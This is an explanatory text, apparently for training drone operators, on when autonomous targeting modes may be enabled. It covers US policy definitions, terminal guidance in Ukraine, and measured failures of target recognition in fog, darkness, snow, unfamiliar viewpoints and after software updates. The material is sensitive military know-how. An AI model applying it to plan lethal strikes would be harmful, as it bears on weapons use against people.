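# Training military drone operators to judge when an autonomous targeting mode may be enabled

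## What an operator switches on in an autonomous targeting mode

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. The largest drones release missiles or bombs and return to base. The most common type built in Ukraine, the first-person-view (FPV) drone, is small and cheap. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and often steers the drone into the target, where it explodes. A loitering munition also destroys itself when it strikes, but it can first wait over an area until a target appears.

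Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, attributed 95% of battlefield strikes to drones (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, gives a lower estimate of roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones need a continuous link to a pilot, and an enemy can often defeat a radio-controlled drone by jamming its link.

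An autonomous targeting mode is a setting in which the drone itself does some or all of the pilot's work of finding, identifying, tracking and striking a target. A person still decides whether to enable the mode, and to decide well, they need to know which tasks the drone will take over once it is on. These tasks vary between drones and, on some drones, between settings.

### The steps of a strike, and who performs them

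When a target must first be found, a strike has six steps: search, detection, identification, selection, approach and impact. Detection is only noticing that something stands out from the background. Identification is determining what it is, such as a truck or a tank. Selection is deciding to attack it. People often confuse identification with selection, but an operator should keep them separate, because a program's correct labeling of a vehicle as a truck does not establish whether anyone should attack it.

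| Mode | Search and detection | Identification | Selection | Approach and impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Cueing of possible targets | Machine marks objects; person may search too | Machine proposes a label; person judges it | Person | Person, unless the drone also has terminal guidance |
| Terminal guidance onto a locked target | Person, sometimes with cueing | Person, sometimes with cueing | Person, by locking on | Machine |
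| Supervised autonomous engagement | Machine | Machine | Machine; person watches and can stop it | Machine; person watches and can stop it |
| Unsupervised search and attack | Machine, in an area that a person set beforehand | Machine, from target types that a person set beforehand | Machine | Machine |

In manual flight, the operator controls everything through the link to the drone. If that link fails, the drone may circle or fly to a preset point, but it cannot complete the mission, according to the defence news site TWZ.

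With cueing, recognition software scans the camera picture and marks, labels and tracks the objects it detects. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, detects targets and locks onto them from about a kilometre away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. ZIR's labels include civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, artillery and infantry. A person still has to look at the marked object and decide whether to attack it, so a drone limited to cueing needs its link to the operator as much as a manual one does.

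With terminal guidance, the operator finds a target and locks the drone onto it, and the drone steers itself to the target in the last part of the flight. The American Switchblade, a small loitering munition, works this way. TWZ classes the feature as an aid that raises the chance of a hit, which is fair if the operator has designated the right target.

Supervised autonomous engagement is a much larger step, because the machine now selects the targets. The operator can call off an attack only if the link works, the picture is clear enough to judge by and there is enough time. Unsupervised search and attack removes that check. Someone sets the area and target types before launch, and the drone attacks whatever matches. This mode predates current AI. Israel's Harpy drone has homed in on radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions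 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on Just Security, an online law and security forum.

A drone does not belong in the last row of the table just because it flies without radio contact. In its basic form, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 flies hundreds of kilometres with no operator in control, but it goes to fixed coordinates that a person chose before launch and does not search for targets.

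### Where US policy draws the line

Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and CSIS found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything uncrewed. The usual reference point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the department to update it.

Under that text, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it can select targets and engage them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Target selection is the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" make clear that the department means the choice to attack, which is the fourth step of the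 strike sequence, although the definition could be mistaken for the third step.

A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A class of targets, or a model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who picks out four tanks crossing a bridge has selected a group. Setting a drone to attack any tank of that model does not count as selecting targets under the directive, and leaves the selection to the drone.

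When an operator selects a group of targets, the drone may have some choice within that group. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, selected the final target groups on their screens, while software on each drone could identify and prioritise targets and continue after the signal failed. On that account, the raid fits the semi-autonomous definition, even though the operators may not have picked the exact aircraft each drone hit.

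The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target, but the operator must still decide what to engage. The department calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if a person supervises it and can override it.

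A single drone can come close to meeting the definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its users intend. The American manufacturer Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can recognise and track targets by itself and, according to the company's marketing, carry out the whole mission under an operator's supervision. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the military reportedly uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by standing procedure.

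Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a crew used such a weapon autonomously or under operator control. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts took this as fully autonomous use, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says a human operator performs the drone's precision strikes. The crew, however, should always know, so the Department of Defense requires controls that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

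### The hard case: a seeker that switches on after launch

Operators can fire some homing munitions towards a target before the seeker, the sensor that guides the weapon, has detected anything. The seeker switches on during the flight, and the weapon homes in on whatever the seeker detects. Nobody confirms the target at that point. Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon system seems to cover these munitions.

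The Department of Defense nevertheless counts such munitions as semi-autonomous, provided they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" when the seeker activates are ones the operator selected. The basket is the space within which the seeker can find and home on an object.

An operator can fire the same munition, with the same hardware and software, with or without selecting a specific target. An operator who fires at a tank they are watching, alone in a field with no other vehicle within the seeker's reach, has selected the target. If the operator instead fires towards a road where somebody saw a tank ten minutes ago, the target will be whichever vehicle the seeker finds, which could be the tank or an ambulance that resembles it closely enough to the sensor.

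Whether a munition counts as "semi-autonomous" therefore depends partly on what the operator does, and on facts the operator has to check: how recent the sighting is, what else is nearby, and how far things can move while the weapon is in the air. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers more than 800 metres in a minute. The department also puts no number on the probability. A crew can follow the best available procedure in a busy street and still leave a poor chance that the seeker will find only the chosen vehicle.

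Groups raise the same difficulty. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks individually and calls for the Pentagon to clarify this, but it suggests that the search would break the chain of human judgement. The text of the directive supports that suggestion. Unless someone has followed the tanks as they dispersed, the drones can match a vehicle to a type but cannot establish whether it belonged to the formation, and the department does not count a type of tank as a specific target group.

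### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukrainian troops call terminal guidance "last-mile navigation". Its appeal is that a drone already locked onto a target can follow it without a signal from the pilot, which can fail or lag near the end of a manually flown attack. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, CSIS reports, so a pilot may lose control just before impact. Ukrainian jamming also interferes with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings can cut the signal. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

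Operators can also avoid jamming without autonomy by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the picture and the controls with no radio signal to jam. These now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). With a cable, a person can fly the drone all the way to the target. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and the department gives wire-guided ones as an example.

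The operator's part in a terminal-guidance attack is clearest in VGI-9, which manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems. The pilot enters a code to activate the targeting function, then flies manually toward the target area while watching the video and signal strength. If jamming interrupts the link on the way, the pilot can have the drone hold its height, speed and direction. Near the target area, the pilot searches for the target, confirms it in an enlarged inset of the video, and activates the lock.

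The pilot searches for, detects, identifies and selects the target before switching the mode on. The drone then flies to the selected point without needing further input. While the link holds, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards thinner armour, but if the link is lost, the pilot can no longer intervene.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the handover at a test site outside Kyiv. The drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, comes from a company called The Fourth Law, and its guidance unit takes control for the last 500 metres. The pilot selected a target, an old car that a company employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash appeared on the monitor, he let go of the stick and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car. The flash correctly indicated that the drone had locked on, but not whether the person inside the car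 was an enemy. In combat, the crew has to determine that before the drone locks on.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the engagement. One person may therefore approve the target while another locks onto it, and both need to have the same vehicle in mind.

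Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. According to the same report, autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from 10–20% to 70–80% and reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These figures are consistent with each other, because if each drone succeeds with probability *p*, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, which is eight at 12.5% and 1.3 at 75%.

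These figures are estimates from interviews in 2024 and early 2025 with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product. They do not come from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the lock. The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. A 75% hit rate is 7.5 times that of a novice who hits 10% of the time, but only 1.5 times that of a pilot who already hits half the time. CSIS puts the overall improvement at three to four times, well below the eightfold gain between its lowest rate without the lock and its highest rate with it.

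A hit means that the drone reached roughly what the pilot had chosen. Ukrainian operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that a drone is likely to hit the tank or trench, but not necessarily its weakest point. The 70 to 80% hit rate does not measure how often the pilot chose the right target. If the pilot selects the wrong car, a drone that reliably reaches it makes the error more harmful, because a manually flown drone would probably have missed.

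### How far autonomy had gone by late 2026

Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of that year's nearly two million drones. Around the time of the 2025 airfield raid, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

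A year later, automatic target recognition and navigation assistance had become routine in Ukraine, CSIS reported in *Defining Autonomy*, but people still selected the targets. In June 2026 pilots were still flying the drones manually, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch, according to the Norwegian technical press article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026). In September the Ukrainian news agency UNN concluded in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. By late October dozens of Ukrainian units had the Lupynis drone, and the head of its test team told NPR that humans select the target.

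Russia appears to have gone further, though how far depends on the definition of autonomy. *Defining Autonomy* says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but it also says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. By end-to-end autonomy, CSIS means that a machine takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. Directive 3000.09 sets a lower bar, requiring only that a weapon select and engage targets without an operator. According to Just Security, the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly do both. If so, it meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

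On 2 December 2026, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance, as Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets by themselves. The drones used against Kyiv may or may not have done so, because autonomous guidance can also mean navigating to a place that a person chose.

### The choice before the operator

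The law of war binds people who use any autonomous targeting mode. Distinction requires them to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions require them to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes checking what the target is and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon with such a mode to act lawfully and with appropriate care.

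A drone on terminal guidance can fly the approach perfectly, and the strike can still breach all three rules if the crew locked onto the wrong object or if people walked into view just after the lock. When the drone also selects the target, the crew has to judge in advance everything it might find in the search area, which is the ground where it can find and strike something once the mode is active. An operator who has a target in view, or an area where they expect one, can enable the mode, wait until the picture or the surroundings improve, use a less autonomous mode such as manual control through a cable, or not strike.

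## How weather, light, terrain and jamming reduce target recognition

Waiting for a better picture helps only if the operator knows what makes a picture better for the recognition software, which can differ from what makes it better for a person. The starting point is the system's tested conditions, meaning the range of weather, light, terrain, targets and interference in which someone has measured its performance. If a manufacturer reports that a drone recognises 90% of vehicles, that figure holds for the season, ground and camera of the test. It may also hold in other conditions, but only testing in them can confirm that.

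Most current recognition software is a neural network. Developers feed it labelled images, and a training program adjusts it until its labels mostly match theirs. The network relies on whatever pixel patterns separated tanks from everything else in the training images, not on a written rule that a tank has tracks and a turret. These patterns can include the sand behind the tank. If a new image lacks them, the network still outputs either a labelled box or no box, with no warning that the image is unlike the training images.

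Developers may also train a network on snow scenes without measuring how well it performs in snow. Snow is then still an untested condition, even though the training set included it.

Some of the most detailed recent measurements concern people rather than vehicles. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) took two sets of clear daylight drone images made for search and rescue and added nine effects, such as smoke and darkness, each at three strengths. They then ran three detectors of different designs on the altered images. Each detector marks an object when its score passes a cut-off, which they set using clear images and then kept fixed, as a crew would in the field. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are at Flower Mound High School, released their code and all their results so that others can repeat the tests. The table gives the detection rate, the share of people found, at the strongest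 level of each effect, as a range from the worst of the three detectors to the best.

| Effect | Wilderness images from high altitude | Staged rescue scenes from lower altitude |
|---|---|---|
| None (clear daylight) | 74.5–79.2% | 87.9–89.1% |
| Sun glint on water | 61.4–68.2% | 62.9–66.6% |
| Smoke | 14.8–40.7% | 30.3–39.1% |
| Dust | 7.1–10.4% | 5.0–16.0% |
| Rain | 0.3–5.6% | 77.8–85.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.0–0.3% | 32.9–47.8% |
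| Low light | 0% | 0% |

These effects are computer-generated, and the authors did not match their strength to measurements from real fires or storms, so the scores cannot be used to predict how a military drone will perform on a given day. They are good evidence, however, that a detector that scores well in clear air can score close to zero in conditions that crews regularly meet.

### Fog, smoke, dust, rain and snow

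Particles in the air do two things to a picture. They block some of the light coming from the target, and they scatter other light into the camera, which lays a pale veil over everything. Vinaykumar and Kamasani modelled smoke and dust with a standard equation for this:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*)

Here *J* is the brightness a point would have in clear air, *t* is the share of its light that reaches the camera, *A* is the brightness of the veil and *I* is the brightness the camera records. If a truck has brightness *J*₁ and the field behind it *J*₂, the camera records a difference of (*J*₁ − *J*₂)*t* between them. In the strongest smoke they tested, *t* was about 0.25, so the truck's contrast with the field would fall to a quarter of its value in clear air.

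Recognition in fog gets worse quickly with distance. In uniform fog, if half the light gets through over 500 metres, only a quarter gets through over a kilometre. The same fog can therefore leave a near vehicle easy to recognise and hide one twice as far away. The distance from the drone to the target is what matters, not the general visibility at the launch site.

Detection depends on more than contrast. At the strongest level, smoke and dust reduced the overall contrast of the images almost equally, but the YOLOv11 detector found 39% of the people in smoke and 6% in dust. The test did not isolate the cause, which could be the brown colour, patchiness or grain added to the dust. Operators therefore cannot infer from a good test result in smoke that a detector will work in dust, even if the two images look equally washed out.

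Rain streaks and darkens the image, and drops on the lens can cover the target. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for recognising objects in military imagery, told The Wire China that a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera. A small drone with a single camera has the same weakness.

In the table's rain row, the detectors lost at most 11% of their detections on the lower-altitude images and nearly all of them on the high-altitude wilderness images. Altitude may not be the cause. The rain streaks were scaled to the size of the image, and the wilderness images were 4,000 pixels wide while the others were 640. Most people covered a similar number of pixels in both sets, so the streaks in the larger images were much longer relative to a person. A rain figure from one test is therefore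 of little use for judging another camera unless it comes with the image size and the size of the target in pixels.

Snow changes the background and can cover the surfaces that distinguish one vehicle from another. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), one version of a detector scored 65.5 on undistorted thermal images, 56.4 with synthetic fog and 9.8 with synthetic snow. These effects are a poor copy of real weather, because real snow also changes the temperatures that a thermal camera records. The gap between the fog and snow scores is still a reason not to use a single "bad weather" rating.

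Fog has recurred during the war in Ukraine, and Axe (2026) argued in *Russian troops love fog* that Russian troops could face a very difficult winter if fog is scarcer and Ukraine has better drones. Yet *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) describes research on recognition from the air in fog as limited. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that developers of systems that spot drones from the ground also work mostly with clear-air images.

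### Darkness, glare and thermal contrast

In low light, an ordinary camera collects less signal, and random noise makes up more of the picture. Photographers measure the loss of light in stops, each of which halves the light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's strongest setting cut the light by about 4.5 stops, to roughly 1/22 of its original level. At this setting, which they describe as a dim dusk exposure, not darkness, all three detectors found nobody in either set of images. A different cut-off score would not have helped, because a measure covering every possible cut-off also fell almost to zero.

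The detectors performed very differently when the loss of light was milder. With a third of the light left, one detector still found 45% of the people in the wilderness images, another found 5% and the third found none. Many of the people the other two missed were therefore still detectable in the images. A crew could not have predicted this ranking from daylight results, because the detector that found nobody had performed best in daylight.

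YOLOv11 was also tested on 300 real dusk and night images from another collection, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Some of the failure may come from the unfamiliar setting, because the detector had trained on staged rescue scenes and the night images show lit city streets. The test included no daytime images of the same streets for comparison.

Sun glint on water moderately reduced the number of people the detectors found, and it also made one detector mark far more things that were not people. On the lower-altitude images, that detector's false detections rose from 33 to 655, so only about half of everything it marked was a person. An operator who watches only for missed targets would underestimate the effect of glare.

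Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off. They work in complete darkness, smoke and glare, according to *Admoab-DETR* (2026). Fog interferes with them more, because its droplets are often large enough to absorb and scatter thermal radiation. Their larger weakness is that they can distinguish a vehicle from its background only if the two give off different amounts of heat. A parked truck warms faster than the ground in the morning sun and cools faster after sunset, so the two can match at some point, often around dawn and dusk, and the truck then no longer stands out. A running engine or a recent drive can prevent this. Cloud, rain and wet ground shift the timing, so a crew cannot rely on fixed hours.

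Backgrounds also change through the day. *ThermalDiffusion*, a 2025 paper on producing artificial thermal images, cites a 24-hour study in which vegetation and soil looked nearly identical from 20:00 to 6:00 and had two to three times more contrast by day. The paper attributes the difference to heating by the sun. A vehicle's warm engine may stand out better against the low-contrast night-time background, but a detector tested only by day has no record of performance in those conditions.

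In *Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, Kim and An (2025) write that when contrast is low, thermal detectors tend to miss small objects, draw several overlapping boxes on one object and confuse one class with another. Many thermal cameras adjust contrast automatically as the scene changes, which can also disrupt detection. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), which tested the detection of drones, reports that some targets vanished from the detector's output right after such an adjustment.

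The same study found that changing the camera can matter as much as changing the weather. A detector trained on images from an InfraTec camera scored 0.614 on images from a FLIR camera, close to the 0.625 of a detector trained on FLIR images. But a detector trained on FLIR images scored only 0.459 on InfraTec images, compared with 0.690 for one trained on InfraTec images. A unit that replaces a broken camera with a different model may therefore keep its performance or lose a third of it, and can find out which only by testing.

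### Height, angle, cover and movement

A vehicle twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels. A camera directly above the vehicle records its roof and outline, while a camera at a low angle records its side, wheels and front. A network trained on only one of these views may not have learned patterns that help it recognize the vehicle from the other.

Developers trained an experimental US Air Force targeting program to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost overhead, according to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the true rate was nearer 25%. The article explains that gaps like this are common in military systems because developers cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missile launchers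 from every angle and in every season, as they can pedestrians.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, report a more careful measurement in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*. They trained a detector on thermal drone images of vehicles, nearly all taken from 80 to 120 metres up. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more vehicles, makes fewer false marks and places its boxes more tightly. It is not the percentage of vehicles found. The detector scored 63.3 on new images from the collections it had trained on, 50.8 on a separate collection with a similar viewpoint, and 25.6 on one that a drone filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up.

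The detector did much worse on images taken from 10 metres than from 100, although vehicles look larger from the lower height and a person would probably find them easier to recognise. The low-altitude images also came from a different camera and different places. When Eker and colleagues added ordinary colour photographs from the new locations, converted to grey, to the training data, scores rose by more than eight points in both new collections. Those photographs hold no information about heat, so at least part of the problem came from unfamiliar scenes, sizes and viewpoints.

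Trees, rubble and netting hide parts of a vehicle and add edges that are not part of it. They can hide the feature that would have shown a truck to be an ambulance. Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, give the example of a tank among bushes and a farm tractor parked in almost the same spot. Software that labels objects by their appearance will also tend to label a good decoy as the real thing. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's algorithms could not recognize tanks whose turrets had been blown off, which made them useless for checking whether a strike had worked.

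Movement blurs the image, and the blur gets longer as the image moves faster across the sensor or the exposure lasts longer. Wind, a fast turn or a moving target can all add to it. With even the mildest blur that Vinaykumar and Kamasani applied, the detectors found only between 0.3% and 10.7% of the people in the wilderness images. As with rain, the blur was long relative to the people in those images, and it reduced detection far less in the other set.

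### Jamming

Jamming disrupts the radio link and satellite navigation but does not affect the image the camera captures. Its effect on recognition depends on where the software runs. If the software runs at the pilot's station, it relies on transmitted video and has less usable image data when that video freezes or breaks up. If it runs on the drone, recognition continues as before, but the operator loses the video, so a supervised mode becomes unsupervised.

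Jamming or false satellite signals can also send the drone to the wrong place, where its camera will show different objects from those the crew expected. Some drones avoid this by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data. In 2024, an unnamed source told CNN that Ukraine's long-range drones carried such a system (York, 2024, *NYT*, Kyiv Independent). Fog, darkness or fresh snow can hide the landmarks as well as the targets if the comparison uses a camera. A fibre-optic cable protects the link between pilot and drone from jamming, but it doesn't help the pilot see through fog.

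### Maven in the snow

The best-known military figures on weather come from Maven. York relays a 2024 Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. A second summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

Neither summary gives the number of snow images, their resolution or the soldiers' own score in snow. If snow also made tanks harder for people to identify, part of the software's drop from 60% to 30% came from harder pictures, and only the rest from a weakness specific to the software. These figures are not enough to calculate the size of each part.

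Manson's later account supports the general pattern. Algorithms that had become adequate in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise tanks or find objects in the snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. Scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the algorithms.

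How quickly the algorithms recovered matters to a crew in the first days of a war. Manson told The Wire China that retraining took time, but in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes teams retraining algorithms overnight. These accounts can both be true if each round took a night and the recovery took many rounds. Crews had to work with the weak version in the meantime.

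Maven's software platform is in use across the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that, by all accounts, its performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That judgement covers the whole platform, which combines many sources of data and helps staff plan strikes, and CSIS gives no recognition rates by weather. The 30% figure is therefore out of date and should not serve as an estimate of Maven's performance in snow today. It also does not describe a small drone's own recognition software, which works from a different picture on a much smaller computer. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the US was developing.

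### Why combinations matter

Conditions in the field rarely differ from test conditions in only one way. Suppose five conditions matter (haze, light, flying height, type of ground and movement) and each has three levels. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, possible combinations. A tester who starts from one good day and changes one condition at a time will measure 11 of them (the good day itself, plus two other levels for each of the five conditions) and leave 232 untested.

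Testing every combination of conditions would be slow. About 100 trials are enough to estimate a detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points either way, so the full set would take more than 24,000 trials for one type of target and one version of the software. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had the advantage of working with stored images, but they also applied their nine effects one at a time. With four levels of each effect, counting its absence as one level, there would have been 262,144 combinations.

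An operator cannot fill these gaps by adding up the separate losses. For example, a detector might need a contrast of at least 0.3 to find a truck that has a contrast of 0.8 on a clear day. Haze alone or dusk alone would halve the contrast to 0.4, which is still enough, so a tester who tries them separately will record no loss from either. Haze at dusk would reduce the contrast to 0.2, and the detector would miss the truck. Real detectors have no single sharp threshold, but they can fail in this way whenever two conditions weaken the same feature.

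One condition can also cause another. At dusk a camera may lengthen its exposure to collect more light, which makes even slight vibration blur the image. A detector could therefore pass a low-light test on a tripod and a blur test at noon but still fail in flight at sunset.

### Comparing the day with the test record

Suppose a drone's makers measured a 92% detection rate for trucks. The crew wants to use a mode that finds vehicles by itself, so the operator compares the conditions in the test record with those at the target.

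| Condition | Test record | Today at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 3 km or more | 4 km |
| Light | Daylight, clear or overcast | Midday, overcast |
| Flying height | 80–120 m | 60 m, to stay below cloud at 75 m |
| Ground | Bare fields and grass | Grass |
| Target | Trucks in the open | Truck in the open |
| Camera and software | Camera B, version 4.2 | Camera B, version 4.2 |

Five rows match, but the sixth does not, because the makers never measured the system at 60 metres. A lower drone gets a bigger picture of the truck, but the Dutch results show that a closer view can make detection worse. The operator should treat the detection rate at 60 metres as unknown. It might be 92% or half that, so subtracting a few points as a safety margin would be a guess.

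The operator can wait for the cloud to lift, fly manually at 60 metres, or ask whether another system has a record at that height. If the cloud lifts and every row matches, the operator still needs to check whether the makers tested those conditions together. They may have tested overcast skies only over bare fields, and grass only in sunshine. A useful record shows which conditions the testers met together, because a separate range for each condition doesn't reveal such gaps.

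The comparison has to cover conditions in the target area for as long as the mode will be active. A loitering munition that takes off in good light at 16:00 may still be searching at dusk, and fog often lies in a valley while the launch site is clear.

### What the operator can and cannot see

Some degradation is obvious on the screen. The picture turns pale, grainy or smeared, or the video freezes. The software's marks can also show it. When Americans first tried Maven in Somalia, the boxes it drew around objects flickered, because the software assessed each frame separately and found an object in some frames but not in others. Manson describes this in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) and says analysts found the flicker distracting and soon stopped using the system. Flicker is useful evidence that the object is near the limit of what the software can recognise. Several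 boxes on one vehicle, a label that keeps changing, or marks on rocks and puddles are similar warnings. Software that smooths its output from frame to frame can remove the flicker without improving recognition.

Missed detections are more dangerous than visible errors because the display gives no sign of them. As conditions worsened in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, the detector missed more objects, but the boxes it still drew mostly stayed in the right place. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, it draws no boxes, just as it would if nobody were there. An operator who sees steady boxes on three vehicles can't tell from the boxes whether two more vehicles, or a group of people, are nearby.

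A clear picture does not prove that recognition is working. Software trained on desert images can fail over green countryside that looks normal to a person. If the display brightens or sharpens the video, the operator may also see a better picture than the software receives. During cueing, an operator can search the picture independently to check whether the software misses things a person can find, but nobody can make that check after the operator enables an unsupervised mode.

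Equipment can detect some conditions that people miss. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can cheaply measure the light around it, so it could warn the crew when the scene is darker than the tested range. A light sensor would not help with dust or unfamiliar ground.

### When an update makes the record out of date

A test record covers one version of the software with one camera. When developers retrain a network, they change the numbers it uses to compute every answer, so its answers can change even in conditions they did not mean to affect.

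Vinaykumar and Kamasani measured this side effect by retraining their three detectors on darkened images and testing them again. In the darkest setting, where all three had found nobody, they now found between 6% and 19% of the people. Across the other 24 settings, such as smoke and rain, one detector improved on average and got no more than three points worse in any setting. Another got more than three points worse in 8 settings. The third did so in 17, and it also lost three points in clear daylight. On the real night images, the detector that had gained most in the darkest setting found 4 of 759 people after retraining, up from 2.

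A crew told only that the update "improves night performance" would have been wrong to expect much improvement on real nights, although the claim was true for artificial images. Recognition in smoke might also have become worse without the crew knowing. After an update, the unit needs new tests before relying on the system again, because the old record describes the previous version. It also needs new tests after replacing the camera or changing its contrast settings.

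### Newer models and more sensors

Newer software can partly overcome these problems if it is trained on the right images. Eker and colleagues added real thermal images from each collection to their detector's training data, which raised its score from 50.8 to 67.5 on the similar collection and from 25.6 to 52.3 on the low-altitude one. Maven recovered in Ukraine in much the same way. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* reviews research finding that training on bad-weather images generally helps more than cleaning up the picture before detection.

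Switching to a newer design without adding such images is a weaker remedy. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compared four detectors, including three successive generations of the YOLO family, on increasingly damaged images, and all four lost accuracy in a similar way. A later model may well do better than any of these, but an operator has no reason to assume so from its release date. If its makers demonstrate the improvement in snow or at dusk, those conditions can be added to the tested ones.

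The other solution is to combine sensors, so that a thermal camera or radar takes over where an ordinary camera fails. Wilson and Donnelly write that drones with several sensors can see in rain, fog and smoke, but they report no measurements. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) measures how well combined visible and thermal images detect drones when one of the two is deliberately degraded. Three of the four scores fell by less than 1.2 points in either case. The fourth fell from 88.0 to 87.0 with a poor visible image and to 82.7 with a poor thermal one.

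This result is strong, but it covers only the case in which one sensor fails and the other still works. Fog at dawn may weaken both, because it obscures the visible image at a time when the truck and the ground are equally warm. Combining the two sensors can also spread an error. According to *EGM-Det* (2026), the software may pass on an unreliable sensor's response when the two disagree about part of the scene.

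Battlefield reports agree with the laboratory work but are less precise. *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's Dart drones could see through fog during a Russian attack in November, though a few of the attackers slipped past. A sensor that gives a pilot a usable picture in fog is an advantage, but recognition software may still fail to find a vehicle in that picture or label it correctly. A crew that wants to let the software choose targets in fog needs test results from those conditions to know whether it can do so.

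## What a confidence score and an error rate tell the operator

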